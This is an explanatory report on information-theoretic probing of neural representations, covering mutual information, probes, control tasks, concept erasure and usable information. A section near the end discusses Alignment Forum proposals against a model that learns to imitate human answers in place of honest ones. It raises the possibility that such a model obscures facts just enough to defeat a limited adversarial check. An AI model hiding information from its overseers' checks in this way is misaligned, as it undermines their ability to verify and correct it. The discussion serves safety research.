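# Measuring how much a model encodes a concept with mutual information, and checking whether the concept has been removed

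## Representations, concept labels and three ways to test for a concept

Neural networks process an input in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it and passes the result to the next. The numbers are the network's activations, and the list computed for one input at a chosen layer is the network's representation of that input, written Z. The representations studied in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) include lists of 768 numbers from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and of 4,096 numbers from the larger DeepSeek-LLM-7B.

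These numbers come out of training, and nobody assigns them a meaning. A researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned a human concept (whether a word is a noun, whether a photograph shows a dog, whether a woman wrote a text) therefore has to look for it in Z. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this concept-based interpretability, in which researchers start from a concept that the network might use and search for the parts that correspond to it. Often the concept should not be there. For example, a system that screens job applications should ignore gender, but leaving gender out of its inputs is not enough, because other features of a text correlate with gender.

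### A classifier that was never trained on gender

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) give a simple example in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They deleted every "@" mention of another user from a set of tweets, then trained a network to predict which tweets had contained one. In this network, an encoder reads the words in order and produces a single vector, Z, and a classifier uses Z to predict yes or no.

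The tweets came from 436 users, and annotators had recorded each user's gender from names and photographs. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that men and women wrote equal shares of both the tweets with mentions and the tweets without, so knowing the author's gender would not by itself have helped with the task. Then they froze the encoder and trained a second network to predict gender from Z alone. It was right on 60.1% of held-out tweets, compared with 50% by chance. They say that gender had "leaked" into the representation, and they call an attribute "guarded" when nobody can train a classifier to predict it better than chance.

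A concept label, C, is the value of a human-defined property for one input, such as the recorded gender of a tweet's author. Someone has to choose the rule that assigns these values, so any measurement is of the labels, including the annotators' mistakes and simplifications. Elazar and Goldberg, for example, use two gender categories as an approximation, and note that gender is not binary. An input usually has many labels. The same tweet also has an author of a certain age, a mood and perhaps a dialect, and the list of all its labels is its concept vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), a paper on networks with a built-in layer of human concepts, estimates information about task classes with a formula that requires mutually exclusive classes. The formula fails for concepts because several can be true of one image. Some papers also use "concept vector" for a direction in activation space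 that tracks a concept. This report calls that a concept direction.

### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory measures how much Z reveals about C in terms of uncertainty. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) starts with the amount learned from hearing that a single event of probability p has happened. This amount should never be negative, should be zero if the event was certain, and should grow as the event gets rarer. It should also vary continuously with p and add up across independent events. Only log(1/p) meets these conditions, up to the choice of base, and base 2 gives the amount in bits. The amount depends only on the event's probability, not its importance, so a bit about gender counts as much as a bit about punctuation.

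Entropy is the average of this quantity over the possible labels:

H(C) = Σ p(c) · log₂(1/p(c))

The entropy of a gender label is exactly 1 bit when there are equal numbers of men and women. The entropy of a label with 28 possible values can reach log₂ 28, about 4.8 bits, if all the values are equally common. When a label has two values, its entropy depends only on the probability p of one of them and is usually written H₂(p).

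Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, once Z is known:

H(C|Z) = ∫ p(z) · H(C|Z=z) dz

Observing z cannot increase uncertainty about a concept when averaged over all inputs, but a particular z can leave an observer less certain than before. For example, if a concept is present in 5% of inputs and some z raises that probability to 50%, the uncertainty for that input rises to one bit.

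Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty:

I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

The mutual information between a representation Z and a concept label C lies between zero and the label's entropy, H(C). It is symmetric, so knowing C reduces uncertainty about Z by as much as knowing Z reduces uncertainty about C. A rare concept has low entropy, so its mutual information in bits is low even when the network represents it clearly.

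Often one wants to know what Z adds to something already known. Much of the research on erasing gender uses a set of short biographies from the web, each with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. *MUtE* (2026) puts the set at 399,423 biographies and describes the correlation between gender and occupation in it as severe. A vector that encodes "nurse" therefore carries information about gender even if the network has computed nothing about gender as such. Conditional mutual information takes the known variable, here the occupation B, into account:

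I(Z;C|B) = H(C|B) − H(C|Z,B)

The conditional mutual information I(Z;C | B) can be larger than I(Z;C). Suppose Z and B are independent fair coin flips and C records whether they differ. Z alone gives no information about C, so I(Z;C) is zero, but once B is known, Z determines C, so I(Z;C | B) is one bit.

The last quantity is cross-entropy. All the formulas so far use the true probabilities p(c|z), which nobody has. What a researcher does have is some model q that assigns a probability to each label after reading z, and its cross-entropy is

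H_q(C|Z) = average of log₂(1/q(c|z)) over pairs of z and the actual label c.

A model that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits on that input, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 3.3 bits. The average loss is never below H(C|Z), so it can be used to bound mutual information.

### Independence, and why processing cannot add information

Mutual information is zero exactly when Z and C are independent, that is, when the distribution of Z is the same for every value of C. In that case, no predictor of any size or design can predict C better with Z than without it.

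Weaker conditions are easy to mistake for zero mutual information. Suppose one activation is 0 for every man, and for women is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Its average is 0 in both groups, and a predictor that can only weight and add activations gains nothing from it. This second condition is called linear guardedness. But the activation still determines gender completely, and a predictor that can square it recovers the full bit of information.

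The second basic fact is the data-processing inequality. Suppose Z depends on C only through the input X, as it must when the network computes Z from X. Then

I(Z;C) ≤ I(X;C)

The proof starts from the definition I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z). Conditioning on X as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about C, so I(Z;C) is at most H(C) − H(C|X,Z). Once X is known, Z adds no information about C, so H(C|X,Z) = H(C|X) and the bound equals I(X;C).

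Applied layer by layer, the inequality implies that information about gender can stay level or fall as a tweet moves through the network, but never rise. This holds only if Z includes everything that the later layers read. If connections skip layers, information can bypass a Z that covers only part of the state. Measured by mutual information, the raw text is the best representation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper layers have "learned" more. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) likewise observes that, for image models, mutual information with a fixed set of concepts is greatest when the representation is simply the image. Its method sorts representations into K clusters and measures how much the cluster number reveals about an image's concepts. As expected, the estimate rises as K grows, because the clusters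 discard less.

### What an accuracy figure is worth in bits

The inequality also applies to a classifier that takes Z as input. The classifier's output is a function of Z, so it cannot carry more information about C than Z does. This lets us convert the classifier's accuracy into a lower bound, in bits, on the information Z carries about C.

Take a concept that is true of half of all inputs, and a classifier that gets it wrong 10% of the time, equally often in both directions. Before the output arrives, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards one label has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves

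H₂(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

So the output of a classifier with 90% accuracy conveys 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, just over half of the 1 bit of information in the label.

If a concept is present in 5% of inputs, a "yes" label conveys 4.32 bits and a "no" label 0.07, so the average, or entropy, is 0.286 bits. A classifier that always outputs "no" is 95% accurate, but its output conveys 0 bits about the concept because it never changes. Z itself may still contain all 0.286 bits. A classifier that catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 6% of the others is less accurate, at 93.3%, but conveys 0.11 bits. This is why Akbari and colleagues define chance accuracy as the share of the most common class instead of one divided by the number of classes.

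The same conversion works for the tweets. For a balanced binary label, an output with error rate e carries at least 1 − H₂(e) bits, however the errors are split between the two groups. An accuracy of 60.1% therefore means that I(Z;C) is at least about 0.03 bits. Elazar and Goldberg also trained a network to predict gender directly from the text. Its accuracy was 67.7%, so the tweet itself carries at least about 0.09 bits. This order is consistent with the data-processing inequality but doesn't confirm it, because both figures are lower bounds and either true value could be much higher.

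### Three tests

One way to test for a concept is to estimate I(Z;C). This tests whether Z contains any information about C, regardless of what decoder would be needed to extract it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should mean this quantity when they ask how much a representation encodes. Because the true probabilities are unknown, I(Z;C) always has to be estimated from a finite sample, and the estimate depends on the estimator's assumptions. *Concept Embedding Models*, for example, treats a layer's activity as a mixture of Gaussians with added noise. A positive result shows only that the information is present. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of Z, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, so gender written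 plainly in one activation gets the same score as gender scrambled across all of them by a reversible code.

Training a probe answers a narrower question, which is whether a particular kind of predictor can recover the concept. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict C from Z while the network itself stays fixed. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, stores their vectors, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. Elazar and Goldberg's second network was a probe with one hidden layer. A linear probe might have found less, so a probing result depends on both the representation and the family of predictors that the researcher allowed. The reduction in uncertainty about C that the best member of such a family V achieves is called usable information, or V-information. Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures mutual information,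 so the two quantities are equal when the family has no limits. A limited family may extract less, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measured this gap for grammar in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits about its own syntax tree. A probe built exactly like one of BERT's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, could extract up to 28.0 of them. They wrote that it was an open question whether BERT's own heads do extract them.

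Testing whether a model relies on a concept takes an intervention. In ablation, a researcher deletes or overwrites part of a representation while the model is running and observes how its behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) has a typical design. It takes BERT's vector for the word "ran", removes the information about its part of speech, feeds the resulting vector to the layer that predicts words, and measures the change. For the tweets, a researcher would remove gender from Z, pass the rest to the mention classifier, and see whether its accuracy drops from 77.5%. If accuracy stayed the same, gender would be present and readable in Z but unused, at least as far as accuracy can show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal, which tests what happens without the information, with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another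 to test whether the information is enough to produce a behaviour.

The same review points out a weakness of removal, which is that it assumes a procedure can cut out one property and nothing else. This is a strong assumption for the biographies. *Null It Out* (2020) removed gender from three kinds of representation by repeatedly projecting out whatever a linear classifier could use to predict it. Accuracy at predicting occupations rose by 1.9% for simple word counts and fell by 5.51% for BERT. The fall might mean that the occupation classifier had relied on gender, or equally that the projection also removed some information about occupations, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

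Researchers also use these tests to check whether a concept has been removed from a model. Concept erasure transforms a representation so that the concept cannot be recovered from it, while preserving as much other information as possible. Simai and colleagues aim for full independence between the representation and the concept, I(Z;C) = 0, whereas linear methods guarantee only that linear probes will fail. Unlearning changes the trained model itself so that it behaves, ideally internally as well as in its outputs, as if it had never seen certain training data, such as every biography of one person. There may therefore be no single vector to inspect and no existing label to test for.

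## The view that encoding is mutual information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues treat I(Z;C) as how much a representation encodes about a concept, and a probe as a way to estimate it. This implies that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, which went against the usual advice in 2020 to keep probes simple.

### Why mutual information

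Mutual information is attractive mainly because it counts a concept however the network encodes it, and networks encode some concepts in ways that a linear probe cannot recover. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, studied one such concept in vision transformers, which keep one vector for each patch of an image and another that summarises the whole image. They measured how much these vectors reveal about which features belong to the same object, for example whether an image shows a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle. The summary vector held less than half of this information, and most of what it held was quadratic, meaning that a probe needed products of pairs of activations to extract it.

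I(Z;C) stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of Z, such as a rotation. This also makes it useful for comparing networks, because two training runs can encode the same content along different axes.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe's raw loss is hard to interpret because it depends on how variable the label is. For example, suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no label and a probe for English parts of speech both have a loss of 0.23 bits. The yes-or-no label has 1 bit of entropy, so the first probe has recovered 0.77 bits. The part-of-speech label has 3.61 bits, so the second has recovered 3.38. Subtracting the loss from H(C) makes the two probes comparable in bits, and dividing the result by H(C) gives normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about C that Z resolves.

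Bits also add up across labels, unlike accuracies. Huang and colleagues needed this property because their target was a whole concept vector, with one yes-or-no label for each possible object. The number of possible vectors doubles with each added object, so no dataset could cover them all. They therefore trained a probe to predict each label from Z and the labels before it, then summed the losses to estimate the uncertainty about the whole vector.

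Finally, zero mutual information always means that Z does not help predict C, whereas the accuracy that indicates this depends on how common each label is. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) probed word vectors for Latin grammar. The probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have been right 65% of the time, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero.

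### A lower bound from any probe

Any probe that outputs probabilities gives a lower bound on I(Z;C). If q(c|z) are its probabilities, its cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H_q(C|Z) = average of log₂(1/q(c|z))
= average of log₂(1/p(c|z)) + average of log₂(p(c|z)/q(c|z))
= H(C|Z) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averaged over representations. It measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, is never negative, and is zero only when they match. Substituting into I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z) gives

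I(Z;C) = H(C) − H_q(C|Z) + KL(p‖q) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C|Z)

So the entropy of the label minus the probe's loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between Z and the label. The KL divergence is the gap between this bound and the true value.

In the earlier example, the activation is 0 for men and +1 or −1 for women, with equal numbers of each. The best linear probe gives each gender a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit and the bound is 0. This bound is correct but useless, because the KL divergence is the full bit. A probe that squares the activation has a loss of 0, so the bound is 1 bit and the KL divergence is 0.

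The inequality concerns the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs, so researchers have to estimate that loss on examples the probe did not see in training. A large enough probe can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the examples, even if the labels are random. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the many dimensions of Z make spurious correlations especially easy to find. Even with held-out data, both the loss and H(C) are estimated from a finite sample, so the estimated bound has some sampling error.

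For a given representation and concept, H(C) and I(Z;C) are both fixed, so changing the probe can affect only the KL divergence. The probe with the lowest true loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the probe that performs best, however complex it is. They summarize this as "bigger probes are better", but a bigger probe helps only if it lowers the loss on held-out data.

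Many researchers still use simple probes to estimate mutual information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, trains a linear probe (logistic regression) on each layer and treats its performance as approximating the layer's mutual information with the label. It concludes that each layer adds new features while preserving the earlier ones. This may be true of the features a linear probe can extract. But by the data-processing inequality, the total information about the label can grow only if some arrives from elsewhere in the network, so the result is better read as a claim about how the information is arranged.

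### Simple probes and control tasks

Researchers preferred simple probes because of a reasonable worry. If a large neural network predicts parts of speech from Z, Z may encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned to compute them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell which. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word in a collection of newspaper text that annotators had labelled with 45 tags. They then created a second task by giving each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. Each word kept its random tag in every sentence.

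Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. Its labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and they argue that a good probe has high selectivity.

The probes differed widely in selectivity. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily have come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

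Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that probes use this as a shortcut to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would not show that it represents parts of speech better.

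Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard safeguard. But researchers still disagree about probe size. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some want minimal probes, so that success can be attributed to the representation, and others want the most expressive probe available, to avoid underestimating the information the representation contains.

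### Can the probe learn the task by itself?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice that Hewitt and Liang pose, arguing that in terms of information there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure. This follows from the bound. If Z were independent of C, no probe could bring its expected loss on new data below H(C), however large it was and however much it had memorised, so a lower loss means that Z contains information about the label. The probe contributes knowledge of the mapping from vectors to labels, but mutual information is defined as if this mapping were already known. The real disagreement is over whether the mapping is part of what a network should have learned, and anyone who thinks it is will not accept the argument.

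Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but in a control task each word always has the same tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, and they ask why memorising well should count against a probe when people learn words largely by memory.

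A more basic problem is that success at the control task, which was supposed to isolate what the probe does alone, also depends on Z. The random tag depends only on the word, and Z nearly always identifies the word, so Z contains almost all the information about the random tag too. A perfect probe would find that information, and its selectivity on familiar words would be close to zero. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports an example. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that representations cannot encode a random task.

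In Hewitt and Liang's example of an unselective probe going wrong, the larger probe often labelled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe made fewer mistakes overall, so relying on the simpler one would mislead a researcher more often. The differences in overall accuracy are tiny for parts of speech, but the gap is clearer for finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, where the larger probe was 92.3% accurate and the simpler one 89.0%. Hewitt and Liang also conclude that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure.

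Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction. They rearrange the formula for the bound:

H_q(C|Z) = H(C) − I(Z;C) + KL(p‖q)

A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a low KL divergence, and they interpret the second as the probe having learned the task. The algebra is right, and it matters when comparing layers, because a layer with a lower loss might contain more information or might just be easier to fit. But the bound still holds for a single layer. Even with a KL divergence of zero, the loss only falls to H(C|Z), so a well-fitted probe cannot make a layer appear to contain more information than it does.

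### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probing result needs a baseline. Theirs changes the representation and leaves the labels alone. A control function g takes Z and throws part of it away, and the gain is the information lost:

G = I(Z;C) − I(g(Z);C) = H(C|g(Z)) − H(C|Z)

Their control functions discard context. BERT gives the word "love" a different vector in every sentence, and g replaces each of these with one fixed vector for "love". The gain is then what the rest of the sentence contributes. For this to work, g has to be able to recover the word from its BERT vector. Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, which is plausible because there are uncountably many possible vectors and only countably many sentences. (The same assumption implies that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information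 as the sentence itself.)

The gain turns out to be a conditional mutual information. By definition,

I(Z;C|g(Z)) = H(C|g(Z)) − H(C|Z,g(Z))

Anyone who knows Z can compute g(Z), so learning g(Z) as well tells them nothing new, and H(C|Z,g(Z)) = H(C|Z). Substituting this gives

I(Z;C|g(Z)) = H(C|g(Z)) − H(C|Z) = G

So the gain is the information Z provides about the concept beyond what the baseline provides. The true gain is a conditional mutual information, so it is never negative.

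Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two kinds of control are nearly equivalent. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, its error as an estimate of information has almost the same form as the error in the gain. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of Z. This is true of labels redrawn for every occurrence of a word, but not of Hewitt and Liang's labels, which depend on the word. They also ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion and report that the rankings "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. In their defence, rankings by accuracy and by cross-entropy agreed about as poorly under either kind of control.

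A control task can also be designed to serve the same purpose as a gain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Position is then equally useful for predicting the real and the shuffled labels, so any advantage on the real ones must come from something else. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on did better on the real labels.

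### BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for the multilingual version of BERT in English and ten other languages, including Basque and Urdu. Their labels were each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation, such as subject or object, to the word it depends on, both taken from the Universal Dependencies collection of annotated sentences. For grammatical relations, the probe received both words' vectors.

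The probes were deep networks in which each hidden layer was half as wide as the one before. Each estimate came from training 50 probes with randomly chosen sizes, depths and other settings, selecting the one with the lowest loss on validation data, and measuring its loss on test data. Two baselines without context were evaluated the same way. One was fastText, a published set of fixed word vectors. The other started each word with an arbitrary vector and trained it along with the probe, so it had no information about words missing from the training data.

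In English, the part-of-speech label has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, the probe on fastText 0.39 and the probe on arbitrary vectors 0.64. BERT therefore encodes at least 3.38 bits, or 94% of the total, and its estimated gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. This table gives the figures for all eleven languages, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the label | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain | Left after the word itself |
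|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
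| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.07 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of the label's entropy. For grammatical relations, which depend more on the sentence, BERT did better in all eleven, but its largest gain, in English, was 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT does not seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

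That conclusion depends on the choice of denominator. For English grammatical relations, fastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45. The gain of 0.55 bits is 12% of the label's total entropy of 4.48 bits, but more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. Knowing the words is enough to remove most of the entropy in these labels, so the gain over a good baseline will look small as a share of the total even if the network handles context very well.

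### Why some of the gains are negative

In six languages the estimated gain is below zero, which the theory forbids. The reason is that each of the two losses includes its own KL divergence:

estimated gain = true gain + KL for the baseline's probe − KL for BERT's probe

Subtracting one bound from another does not give a bound. If the bound from the BERT probe is looser than the bound from the fastText probe by more than the true gain, the estimated gain is negative.

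In Turkish, for example, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and the one on fastText left 0.23. If every BERT vector identifies its word, then some probe on BERT can recover the word, look up its fastText vector and apply the fastText probe, which would also leave 0.23 bits. None of the 50 networks came close to that. So BERT's representation of Turkish contains at least 2.80 bits about parts of speech, although the estimate from its trained probe was only 2.67.

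The last column of the table estimates how much uncertainty remains once the word is known, which helps explain why some languages have negative estimated gains. Pimentel and colleagues calculated it by counting how often each word appears with each tag. The true gain cannot be larger than this, because context can only resolve uncertainty that the word leaves. In the three languages where words are most ambiguous (Marathi, Urdu and English), the estimated gain is positive. In all six languages with negative estimates, the word leaves 0.16 bits or less, so a small difference in fit between two probes is enough to change the sign. These limits are rough, because counting underestimates ambiguity in small datasets, where a word that appears only once looks unambiguous. But the estimated gain also seems too high in Korean, where it is the largest of any language at 0.27 bits, nearly twice the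 limit of 0.14.

Pimentel and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the field needs to define how easy information is to extract, and suggest that future work pursue this instead of the amount of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) proposes a quantity for which negative values make sense. It measures how much Z improves a learner's predictions, given the learner's initial beliefs and the examples it has seen. A learner with few examples may overfit a long BERT vector and predict worse than it would without the vector. As the number of examples grows, the quantity approaches I(Z;C), if the true probabilities are among those the learner considers possible.

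### Which activations hold the information

The same bound works for any subset of the activations in Z, so it can help locate a concept as well as measure it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call this intrinsic probing. They studied how few activations in fastText and multilingual BERT are enough to encode grammatical properties such as tense, number and case, across 36 languages.

BERT's 768 activations have far too many subsets to train a separate probe on each. Even a greedy search, which adds whichever activation helps most at each step, would have to train about 38,400 networks to choose 50 activations for a single property. The solution was a probe that needs training only once. It models the vectors for each value of the property (past tense and present tense, say) as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. To get the probe for a subset of activations, one keeps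 their means and covariances and deletes the rest.

They scored each subset by its lower bound on mutual information, divided by the entropy of the property. With the best two activations, fastText's average score was 0.306, about twice BERT's. With 50, the difference fell to 0.053. Roughly 10 activations were enough for most properties in fastText, and about 35 in BERT, so grammar is spread more widely in BERT, though still over less than 5% of its vector.

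Adding an activation to a subset can never lower the true mutual information, but it lowered some of the estimates because the probe overfitted and real activations do not always follow a bell curve. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore gave each set the best score that any of its subsets had achieved, which is still a valid lower bound in principle. A greedy search can also miss activations that are informative only in combination. For example, two activations might each look random alone, while their signs agree for one tense and differ for the other.

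Measuring activations one by one also loses an advantage of mutual information, which is that I(Z;C) stays the same when Z is rotated. Rotation mixes the activations together, so a property encoded in two activations before might be spread across all 768 afterwards. Intrinsic probing therefore describes the axes a network uses as well as the information it encodes.

### Facts that never change

Mutual information can measure encoding only for a concept that varies across inputs. If a label has the same value for every input, its entropy is zero, so its mutual information with Z is zero, whatever the network has learned. A probe can predict such a label perfectly without using Z, by always outputting that value.

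This becomes a problem in a proposal discussed on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers a model trained to answer questions honestly. The model might instead learn to predict what a human would say, because that can score just as well in training. Keeping the model from knowing much about humans could prevent this. A comment on the post considers using mutual information to enforce that ignorance. An adversary would try to extract the forbidden facts from the model's internal states, and training would continue until the adversary failed.

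According to the comment, this works only if the adversary doesn't already have the answer. That is easy to arrange for a concept like the gender of a tweet's author, which changes from one tweet to the next. But what humans are like does not change between inputs, and nobody can repeat the training in worlds with different humans. An adversary trained to answer questions about humans can therefore learn the answers itself.

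One response is to imagine that the fact varies. *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, a post linked in another comment, starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds in which the secret, such as a password, differs. The AI may act only in ways that have zero mutual information with the secret. This gives a fixed fact an entropy, but the result depends on which worlds the distribution includes. Suppose the secret is the three-digit code of a lock, and in every world a burglar tries the codes from 0 to 500 in order. Whether the burglar gets in depends on the code, so the AI isn't allowed to react to a break-in. Adding worlds in which the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501 would remove the correlation, and the AI would then be allowed to react.

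Even with a suitable distribution, an output can have zero mutual information with the secret and still allow someone to recover it. The same post describes an AI that sees a series of public coin flips and writes down the password in binary, flipping each digit whose coin came up heads. The output is statistically independent of the password, so their mutual information is zero, but anyone who remembers the coin flips can recover the password. Conditional on the coin flips, the mutual information equals the password's full entropy. The post suggests requiring that the output reveal nothing about the secret even to someone who knows some function of the AI's input.

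A more practical idea is to turn the fact into a question with many answers. "Paris is the capital of France" is always true, but the capital of the country mentioned varies from sentence to sentence, so a probe could try to predict it from Z. However, the country determines the capital, so if Z identifies the country, it contains all the information about the capital, even if the network has never learned any capitals. A probe with enough training examples will itself learn which capital goes with which country. The comment on the Alignment Forum suggests limiting the adversary's time or computing power so that it cannot learn the facts, but adds that the model might then obscure the facts just enough to defeat a limited adversary.

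## The view that only extractable information counts

The example of capital cities illustrates a general problem with mutual information. If a network gives every input a different vector, Z contains exactly as much information about any concept as the raw input does, whatever the network has learned.

The proof is short. Call the input X and the network f, so that Z = f(X). If different inputs always get different vectors, there is a function g that turns each vector back into its input. Applying the data-processing inequality to f and then to g gives

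I(X;C) ≥ I(Z;C) ≥ I(g(Z);C) = I(X;C)

Both ends are the same quantity, so I(Z;C) must equal it too.

Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT in the paper that proposed measuring encoding with mutual information. They accepted that, on this measure, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors makes little sense. Their gain has the same problem because, with perfect probes, it equals the information a sentence gives about a label beyond what the word gives. That is a property of English or Turkish, not of BERT. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of replacing each sentence with a unique whole number. These numbers have the same mutual information with every linguistic property as BERT's vectors do.

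The proof assumes that no two inputs share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. They showed that the function is not zero everywhere by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero, then showed that training by gradient descent cannot move the weights into that set. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no two with the same vector.

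Because the theorem also covers random initial weights, an untrained network encodes as much about parts of speech as a trained one. The theorem guarantees only that the vectors differ, and the difference can be small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart, so a little noise could make them indistinguishable. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's vectors for every position, in 28 seconds each on average. Their algorithm tries candidate words one position at a time until the network reproduces the vector. They conclude that when a probe fails, the information is not missing, so the probe must have been unable to extract it.

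The same problem arises with images, where the raw image scores highest on mutual information. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* concludes that a useful representation must both preserve information and make it easier to decode.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle about encrypted messages. An enemy's intercepted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors. Each predictor gives probabilities for the labels, either after reading z or without any input:

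H_V(C|Z) = the lowest average of log₂(1/q(c|z)) that any q in V achieves
H_V(C) = the lowest average loss that V achieves without reading Z
I_V(Z→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|Z)

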